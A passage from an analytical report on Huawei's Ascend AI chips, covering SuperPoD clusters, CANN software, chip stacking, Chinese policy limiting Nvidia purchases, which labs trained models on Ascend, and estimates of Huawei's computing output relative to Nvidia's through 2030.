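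The arithmetic assumes that every chip works at full speed all the time. Congestion prevents this, as do jobs that need distant chips to exchange a lot of data. The arithmetic also leaves out electricity. SMIC's older process needs more power for each calculation, and the network uses power too. Huawei says that new optical units will save more than 550 kilowatts in a later system of 4,096 chips, or over 130 watts per chip, which gives some idea of how much power conventional optical modules use.

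More chips also mean more failures. If each chip failed once in five years, again an illustrative rate, a SuperPoD would lose one about every five hours, while 1,214 B300s with the same computing power would lose one about every 36 hours. The design by Liao and colleagues includes a spare chip in each rack to replace one that fails. They estimate that a cluster of this size would have a network failure every 98.5 hours, compared with every 13.8 hours in a fully switched network. That estimate counts only failures of cables and switches.

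### What has shipped

Huawei first showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in public at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Li's *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* (2026). Jin reported in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (2026) that the system on display had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number announced in 2025.

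In September Huawei said that its Ascend 950 "supernodes", its other name for these linked systems, had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that cloud rental would start on 30 September in China and 30 November abroad. The cloud system again has 1,024 chips and reaches 2 exaflops at four-bit precision, about twice as much as a rack of 72 B300s but less than a Rubin rack.

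The 950DT was in use by November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the first cluster built with it had started operating for foreign customers the previous week. Huawei and several other Chinese companies spent 1 billion yuan, about US$150 million, on the project. At the price Epoch AI assumes, that would not quite pay for the 8,192 chips of a full SuperPoD, let alone the building or the network.

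The 950DT and smaller systems of Ascend 950 chips have shipped. There is no good evidence yet that a customer is running the 8,192-chip version, which Huawei promised for the fourth quarter of 2026.

Huawei has delivered many more of the older systems. By September 2025, it had deployed just over 300 for more than 20 customers. A year later, its rotating chairman, David Wang, said it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) noted that he did not say how many chips each supernode could contain. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) described the 1,000 as 910C systems.

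### The Ascend 960

Wang also brought forward the next generation, which had been due in late 2027. Huawei now expects to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. This time the version with faster memory comes first, which suggests that Huawei expects its HBM supply to improve.

The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is 2.4 times the 950DT's bandwidth, slightly more than the doubling Huawei had announced. Its computing power should also double, to 2 petaflops at 8-bit precision and 4 petaflops at 4-bit. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the chip on the same process as the 950, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which make manufacturing harder.

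The 960 SuperPoD has become smaller than planned. In 2025 Xu announced a system of up to 15,488 chips for late 2027. The version Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips and about the same eight-bit computing power as 8,192 of the 950s. Huawei may still build the larger version, but fewer, stronger chips would make the network easier to manage.

Part of the improvement comes from placing optical components close to the chips instead of in separate plug-in modules. TechNode reported Huawei's claims that 5,500 of its new units replace 40,000 conventional modules and that the system will be available 99.8% of the time. Customers have not yet been able to test either claim.

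### CANN against CUDA

This hardware is of little use unless programmers can get good performance from it. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, includes a driver that controls the chip, a runtime that manages programs and memory, and libraries of ready-made routines. Another component converts models written in common frameworks such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend.

Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing programs to Ascend as "almost friction-free". Their measurements show that CANN's best routines are efficient. On one of the main calculations in DeepSeek's models, their routine used 65.4% of an Ascend die's arithmetic capacity, compared with 66.7% of an H800's for DeepSeek's own routine. But the paper has 46 authors, and few customers can assign that many specialists to one model.

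CANN is weaker when a customer needs something that Huawei's engineers have not already optimised. Nvidia has spent years fixing problems that leading AI companies found by pushing its chips to their limits, and CANN has had fewer demanding users. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and reports that DeepSeek once failed to complete a training run on Ascend even with Huawei's engineers on hand. Huawei's AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, by Wang's count.

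Software can greatly change how fast the same chips run. Epoch AI cites tests of an Nvidia rack in which each chip produced 1,920 tokens a second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. That gap is nearly as large as the difference between the specifications of a 950 and a B300.

Earlier Ascend chips were also hard to program. They mainly applied one instruction to a whole block of data at a time, which is efficient but does not suit programs written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 adds hardware for CUDA's approach, in which many small threads follow the same instructions but can handle scattered pieces of data. Huawei took the problem seriously enough to use part of the chip's smaller die for this hardware.

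Huawei is also opening its CANN software to outsiders. Xu promised to make most of it open source by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says Huawei has since released many components. Chinese laboratories are short of Nvidia chips, so they now have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults. If enough of them do, CANN could improve quickly, but many still choose Nvidia when they can.

### LogicFolding

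Better networks and software help Huawei use the chips it has. It plans to make much better chips without extreme ultraviolet machines by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Both LogicFolding and the SuperPoD are part of the Tau Scaling Law, which Ren endorsed in July. Tau stands for the time a system spends moving and processing data, and Huawei aims to reduce it everywhere from the wires inside a chip to the links between racks.

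An ordinary processor has one layer of transistors, and some signals have to travel a long way across it. LogicFolding divides a block of circuits between two layers and joins them with hybrid bonding, which presses tiny copper pads together without solder. This allows far more connections than the soldered joints in a typical HBM stack. Some signals can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and power. Twice as many transistors can also fit in the same area without being made smaller.

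Huawei is starting with phone processors. For its folded Kirin chip of 2026, it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher top speed. Epoch AI found that the chip does not achieve the last two gains at the same time. Huawei measured the power saving at a lower speed and voltage, and the extra speed at full voltage.

AI processors are much harder to stack than phone chips. If 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, only about 35% of dies the size of the 950's would work at the same defect rate. If Huawei paired dies at random, both layers would be good in about 12% of stacks of the larger dies, compared with 49% for phone dies. Testing dies before bonding could avoid some of this waste, but bonding itself would cause some failures.

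Heat is another obstacle, because stacked layers are harder to cool and an Ascend chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor. But China has experienced chip-packaging companies, and US rules do not explicitly cover much of the equipment for hybrid bonding. Huawei plans to practise on several generations of phone chips before it makes the first folded Ascend in 2030.

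## 2025 to 2026: Beijing and Chinese AI laboratories turn to Huawei

Huawei sells its Ascend chips in a market that Beijing has partly closed to Nvidia. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), an Epoch AI article by Blablová and Rahman, traces the government's worry about hardware to at least 2017, when its plan for leading in AI by 2030 identified hardware as a weak point. For years officials urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies mostly bought Nvidia's. In 2025 officials began telling them not to buy certain chips.

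### Beijing's limits on Nvidia

In August 2025 Washington started licensing sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then reportedly told companies to cancel their Nvidia orders, according to *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), a study by Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

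Two months later, Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. State-funded projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Private companies could still hope for permission to import Nvidia chips.

Some cities have also set targets. Shanghai's plan for 2024 and 2025 called for more than half of the chips in new AI computing centres to be Chinese by 2025. The city of Beijing aimed to be able to build such centres entirely from Chinese hardware and software by 2027. It could meet that target and still run many Nvidia chips, because the target only covers what the city is able to build.

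The Trump administration then allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, but this time Beijing held up the sales. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to a report in The Information summarised in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to give Chinese processors priority for inference.

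Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China by late August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, ByteDance and Tencent received some of them, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

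Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, after sales of US$2.4 billion in the quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

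The US$2.4 billion sales figure suggests that few of the 600,000 stored chips had found a buyer. At the end of October, an unofficial seller was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, roughly US$35,000 a chip, US$2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips.

The stockpile also gives some idea of how much computing power Beijing's policy was keeping from Chinese AI companies at a time when they were short of it. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, with more memory. If a 910C does 60% of an H100's work, as DeepSeek's researchers estimated, the H200s in Hong Kong could do more computing than all of the roughly 800,000 Ascend chips that Huawei made in 2025.

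Beijing's division of the market suits Huawei, whose chips compete best in inference. But officials would probably not have offered the leading laboratories Nvidia chips for training if they thought Huawei's Ascend chips were already as good for that work. The known instructions also favour Chinese chips in general, and Huawei benefits most because it is the largest Chinese producer.

### Which models used Huawei's chips

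Before 2025, Chinese laboratories did very little training on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90% had been trained on Western chips. The first reported to have been trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

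More laboratories now say they train on "domestic chips", but that phrase covers many makers besides Huawei, and "training" can mean either pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions, reason or use tools, usually with much less computing.

| Model and developer | Chips | Work done on them | Huawei's chips? |
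|---|---|---|---|
| R2, DeepSeek | Ascend | Attempted training | Yes |
| V4, DeepSeek | About 16,000 allocated to the company | Inference, and some training at an unspecified stage | Yes |
| Xing 4.1, China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training through to inference | Yes |
| Pangu Ultra, Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend processors | Training | Yes |
| Ling, Ant Group | A mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon | Training | Partly |
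| LongCat 2.0, Meituan | More than 50,000 Chinese chips | Pre-training | Unconfirmed |
| Seed-OSS, ByteDance | Chinese chips | Pre-training | Unconfirmed |
| Qianfan-VL, Baidu | More than 5,000 Kunlun P800s | Continued pre-training | No, Baidu's own |

The entries for V4, Pangu Ultra and LongCat come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026), a technical analysis for a newsletter on Chinese technology. Hugging Face described Ant's and Baidu's work. 정 reported ByteDance's work but did not name the chipmaker.

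Meituan, a food-delivery company, has not named its supplier either. Its LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 48 billion for an average token. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for pre-training at six operations per active parameter per token. With the 35 trillion tokens that Meituan disclosed, that gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips could plausibly do this in about 33 days. They also note Meituan's disclosure that each chip it used had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950, and suggests its older 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another company. The 910B is a good guess, but the evidence is not strong enough to count the largest known training run on Chinese chips as Huawei's.

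### DeepSeek

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model that January, Chinese officials had encouraged the laboratory to use Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but failed because of persistent technical problems, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on inference.

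The usual complaints about Chinese hardware were unstable chips, slow links between chips and weak software, any of which can ruin a training run. These problems matter less for inference, because an operator can run many separate copies of the finished model, and if one fails, the others keep running.

DeepSeek has since made its models easier to run on Ascend. When it released V3.1 in 2025, it said the model's new eight-bit number format was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. The 910C does not support eight-bit floating-point numbers, so DeepSeek had to convert its models to eight-bit whole numbers to run them on that chip. The Ascend 950 does not require this conversion. V3.2, also released in 2025, ran on Ascend and Cambricon chips from the day it was released.

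The evidence on V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026, is harder to interpret. DeepSeek said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei announced that its 950 systems would support it. Reuters later reported that some of the model's training had been done on Ascend chips. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Huawei did not specify which stage of training.

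In July 2026, a transcript leaked online from a private meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours. Liang reportedly told them that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day under realistic conditions if they ran mostly V4 Flash, the smaller version of the model. With the larger V4 Pro, they could process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. DeepSeek's revenue and prices imply demand of 3 to 10 trillion a day from its paying customers. The Huawei chips could therefore plausibly serve most or all of those customers, especially since V4 Flash already handles much of the traffic.

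The same chips could do much of DeepSeek's post-training. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely. Producing the answers takes most of the time, and it is the same work as inference. The claim that Ascend did some of the training could therefore be true even if Nvidia chips did all of V4's pre-training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, still keep their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

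### China Telecom's 8,192 chips

China Telecom's Xing 4.1 is the best-documented case of pre-training a large model on Ascend. The state-owned telephone company formally launched it on 4 December 2026, after releasing it for anyone to download, according to IT之家's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练* (2026). It has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them for each token and can take in a million tokens at once. Huawei confirms in 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) that training used 8,192 processors linked in its SuperPoDs.

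Researchers at the company's Xingchen AGI Lab explained in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) how they fitted the model to the chip. The 910C has strong circuits for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up most of a model, but its circuits for other operations and its memory bandwidth are weaker. Each layer of a model needs some of those other operations, for example to choose which experts will handle a token. A model with many thin layers therefore leaves the matrix circuits idle while those operations run.

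China Telecom compared a design with 60 layers to one with 45 wider layers. Both had 256 experts in each layer, and the total width was the same:

60 × 1,536 = 45 × 2,048 = 92,160

The company chose the 45-layer version, which trained about 10% faster. It also stopped dividing the layers among groups of chips that work in sequence, where later groups must wait for earlier ones. That raised training speed by another 16.1%.

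Some of the gains came from the ordinary processors that send work to the AI chips. If one of these processors is busy with a background task, its instructions arrive late, and thousands of AI chips may have to wait. Engineers reserved some processor cores for training and moved background work elsewhere. This raised throughput by 1% to 2% on a cluster of 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on the full 8,192, because a small delay holds up more chips in a larger cluster.

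The most impressive inference result is a 4.68-fold speedup in processing long prompts over a simpler design. *TeleChat to Xing4* presents this as a measurement in its summary, but its detailed results show that the figure came from Huawei's simulation software, which the researchers warn may overestimate performance. Like the other gains, the speedup is relative to another China Telecom design on the same chip, so it doesn't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia.

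The finished model is competitive among Chinese models of moderate size. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reported that it ranked third for coding and joint third for agent tasks in November on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. It scored 96.2 on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leaders. But several of the models ranked near it were "Flash" versions, which developers build for speed and low cost.

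Despite DeepSeek's failure in 2025, a customer can therefore complete a large pre-training run on Ascend with enough engineering and a model designed around the chip's weaknesses. China Telecom says it is already training a model with a trillion parameters on Ascend, but it had published earlier models for Huawei's hardware and software, and few laboratories have that experience. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) observed that many Chinese teams adapt their models to run on domestic chips, but very few pre-train models of this size entirely on them.

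China Telecom is also state-owned, unlike DeepSeek, so it has strong reasons to show that Chinese technology works, even if Nvidia's chips would have been quicker. Its success is good evidence of what Ascend can do, but weaker evidence that a private laboratory with a free choice would use it.

### "To become Nvidia"

In the talk to new graduates that Huawei published in September 2026, Guo Ping, chairman of its supervisory board, said that in computing "Huawei's goal is to become Nvidia", and that its strength lay in supporting other companies' models, according to Zhou's translation. Huawei also develops its own models, including the Pangu series.

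DeepSeek and China Telecom fit that description well. Both build their own models and get chips, software and sometimes engineers from Huawei. Supplying other developers also makes Huawei more useful to Beijing than a successful model of its own would. If one laboratory fails, the others can still use the chips, and improvements Huawei makes for one customer may help the next.

Guo considered China behind in computing power, roughly level in talent, and ahead in applying AI because its industries cover almost every field. He told the recruits that Huawei's own abilities would limit it more than outside pressure would. He said sanctioned companies usually end up "in jungle" or "in prison", and that Huawei was trying to open a third path by surviving. Guo's outlook is much more modest than Ren's prediction that China will overtake the United States in chips.

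Becoming another Nvidia is a strange ambition for a national champion, since Nvidia's strength comes from customers who choose it, and many of Huawei's customers cannot freely buy Nvidia's chips. Beijing's limits give Huawei time and orders, and the orders help it find faults in its products, but the limits do not make laboratories prefer its Ascend chips.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei supplies far more AI chips than its Chinese rivals. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 in 2025, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for Huawei. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has reported more than 10,000 in use.

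Alibaba and Baidu may be more troublesome competitors for Huawei because they are also large buyers of chips. Each has a cloud business, its own models and a chip subsidiary, so it can be the first customer for its own chips and train models without Huawei's support. In November 2026 第一财经 reported that Alibaba's Qwen team was training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, and that Baidu expected its Kunlun M100 to be ready for mass production by year-end.

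These companies also compete for scarce parts. In 2026, ByteDance signed a US$7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, the memory maker that is China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory. Tencent already had a long-term deal with CXMT. The agreements may be mostly for ordinary memory, but Huawei still cannot assume that CXMT will put Huawei's needs first.

Other Chinese organisations are working on software that would make it easier to switch between chipmakers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops FlagOS, which supports 35 AI chips from 21 manufacturers, as 정 reported. FlagOS sits between the model and the chip and lets developers write a program once and run it on several makers' hardware. DeepSeek wrote some of V3.2's routines in TileLang, a programming language with a similar purpose. If FlagOS works well, Huawei will find it harder to use CANN to keep customers the way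 Nvidia uses CUDA.

Software that runs on two kinds of chip does not necessarily run on both at once. Chips from different makers use different networks and number formats, which makes it hard to combine them for one large training run. Ant Group's Ling is an exception, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found little public evidence of others. They expect Chinese companies to use mixed hardware for experiments, post-training and inference, and to keep large groups of identical Ascend chips for the main training run.

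If they are right, Beijing will need Huawei most for pre-training, where Huawei's chips are furthest behind Nvidia's. If Beijing wanted chips only for inference, it could spread its orders among several companies. But no other Chinese supplier has publicly documented a pre-training run as large as China Telecom's, except possibly whoever supplied Meituan.

### What laboratories buy when they can

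Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips badly. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with American export rules, according to an October 2026 report that AsiaOne repeated. The orders had a list value of more than US$35 billion and covered almost four times as many chips as Huawei made for all its customers in 2025. The orders may not all be filled, and Beijing may not let all of the chips in.

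The high unofficial price of H200s suggests the same, but a shortage of all chips could also explain it. Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, called computing power the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100. A company that short of chips might buy from both Nvidia and Huawei. Since November, a new US rule on overseas data centres has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

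Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and breakdowns. That final run may use a fifth or less of the project's computing, because researchers also test designs, train smaller versions and do post-training. To replace Nvidia at a leading laboratory, Huawei would therefore need to supply 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year.

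Huawei made enough chips in 2025 to fill several clusters of that size, although most were the weaker 910C. But it sells to hundreds of customers, many of whom need the chips for inference. Beijing could direct the supply to one or two laboratories, but that would leave fewer chips for everyone else. It decided instead to offer the leading laboratories H200s for training, which was easier.

### Market share and sales abroad

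Estimates of Huawei's share of the Chinese market depend heavily on what is counted. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman compared about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs with roughly a million Nvidia chips that reached China legally. SemiAnalysis later put Huawei's shipments that year at 507,000, which would raise the ratio from one Huawei chip for every five Nvidia chips to one for every two. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said in May 2025, while lobbying for permission to sell more chips in China, that Nvidia's share there had fallen to 50%, from about 90% before the export controls.

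A share for 2026 would be even less certain, because it would depend on whether the count included the H200s in Hong Kong, the RTX chips on order, and the chips that Alibaba and Baidu make for themselves. Counting units also treats a 910B as equal to an H200, which can do several times as much work. The numbers do support the conclusion that Huawei is by far the largest Chinese supplier. If Beijing continues to block Nvidia, Huawei's share could rise sharply even if its chips don't improve.

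Guo told the recruits that demand from China's 1.4 billion people was enough for Huawei to survive, but that the company would also develop abroad. Its foreign AI business is just beginning. Besides the Ascend 950 cluster and cloud service for foreign customers, Huawei was preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the fourth quarter of 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*.

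South Korea would be a real test for Huawei, because customers there can buy Nvidia's chips. They would also have to consider the US government's 2025 warning that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate its export controls. Huawei's chips are scarce, so exporting them leaves fewer for Chinese laboratories.

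## How far Huawei trails Nvidia, from 2026 to 2031

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so anyone testing Ren's prediction that China will overtake the United States in chips has to rely on estimates. The most detailed are in Epoch AI's 2026 report *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, which compares Huawei, as a proxy for China's progress, with Nvidia. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

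### Counting chips by their memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the hardest part for Huawei to get. Epoch AI therefore estimates how much memory Huawei has, allows for packaging failures, and divides by the amount each chip needs.

Take the old stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which makes 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts about 122 million for the chips Huawei had made by the end of 2025, including packaging losses. That leaves about 45 million gigabytes for 2026. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% of chips survive packaging:

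45 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000 chips

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because it thinks smuggled memory went into some of the 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

To compare chips of different strength, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's speed in eight-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. An Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C lacks the same eight-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits instead. Epoch AI's published total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

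| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a news report about Huawei's plans, not from a count of memory. The total seems fairly reliable, because The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

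The smuggling estimate is much weaker. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors whose revenue had jumped, treated the extra revenue as sales of smuggled memory at US$15 a gigabyte, and assumed that 80% reached Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. But without any smuggled memory, the total would fall by only about 230,000 chips.

About 43% of the computing power in the table depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026. The chips with fast new memory are also scarce. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

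### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's share of that is:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips, and each does far more work. Its average chip is worth 3.9 H100s, while Huawei's is worth 0.59, a ratio of 6.6. The two advantages multiply:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Huawei could therefore match Nvidia's number of chips and still produce less than a sixth of Nvidia's computing power. The estimates are uncertain, but even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei produces only 6% of Nvidia's output.

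H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed and leave out memory, networks and software. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider because Nvidia's software is better. Estimates for the 910C also vary. Epoch AI counts it as 0.79 of an H100, DeepSeek's researchers put it at 0.6, and Huawei's engineers got about 0.9 on a model they had tuned for the chip.

Ren was talking about China as well as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of the AI computing power made in China, so the whole country would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than 5% of Nvidia's output. The American total would also be higher than Nvidia's alone, since Google and AMD design AI chips too.

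### Why another estimate differs

Chris McGuire, an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a similar comparison in December 2025 while arguing for keeping US export controls. He found that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's figures are 6.75 for 2026 and 17.5 for 2027.

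CFR's starting figure is lower mainly because Huawei's best chip in late 2025 was the 910C, which does more arithmetic than the 950 that followed it. CFR uses the score from the US export rules (speed times bits per operation), which gives approximately:

Nvidia B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

Ascend 910C: 1,500 × 8 = 12,000

Ascend 950: 2,000 × 4 = 8,000

Nvidia's B300 scores 4.5 times as high as Huawei's 910C and 6.75 times as high as Huawei's 950. CFR and Epoch AI nearly agree about 2027, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both relied on the chipmakers' published plans.

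The two estimates for 2026 differ because they assume different numbers of chips. In CFR's central case, Huawei makes a million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, while Nvidia makes 6.75 million. CFR calculates that Huawei's chips would provide less than 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's conversion rates give about 2.5% for the same numbers of chips, so the two methods produce similar results.

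Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production suggest that outsiders can underestimate the company. CFR treated 800,000 chips as a very aggressive assumption for that year, double the highest public estimates, and the US Commerce Department had said that China would make only 200,000. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. But even in CFR's aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, it falls to 2% of Nvidia's computing power because Nvidia's chips improve so much in the meantime.

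### Chinese memory alone, to 2028

Once the foreign stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend much more on Chinese memory makers. SemiAnalysis expects the largest, CXMT, to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI uses this forecast. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Chinese competitors take more. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's HBM, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so some of each year's new capacity adds to output only in the following year.

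With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly a million Ascend 960s, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at around 1% through 2028, though its own figures imply about 0.5% in 2026.

Huawei's total would therefore barely rise above the 880,000 H100-equivalents of 2026. New Chinese HBM would mostly replace the other memory Huawei uses now.

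This baseline probably underestimates Huawei, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory that Chinese companies can already make in quantity. With the 950PR included, chips with Chinese memory total about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI sees no sign of more chips with such slow memory in Huawei's plans through 2029, but it accepts that a severe shortage could change those plans.

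Smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. That would raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Even at a low price, the memory would cost more than US$40 billion, well above Huawei's research budget. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

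### From a memory shortage to weak chips

Epoch AI calculates Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power by multiplying the gap in usable HBM by the gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM. The table assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
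| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 Huawei's main problem is getting memory. By 2028 it has much more, and additional Chinese HBM would still help, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

The 2028 figures depend heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. Early reports said 1 terabyte, but later ones suggested that Nvidia might use as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia used 1 terabyte, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's could be several times higher, though still small.

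Huawei could also put less memory in each chip. It would then need more processors from SMIC for the same amount of memory, and SMIC's production could become the bottleneck.

Epoch AI made only a rough calculation for 2030, with deliberately generous assumptions. It assumes that Chinese factories start 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one outside estimate of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would put the memory in Ascend 980s, each about eight times as fast as a 950, and make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 4.5 million chips.

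Even after such a large increase, Huawei would make only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia would have made two years earlier, in 2028.

### The dates Huawei moved forward

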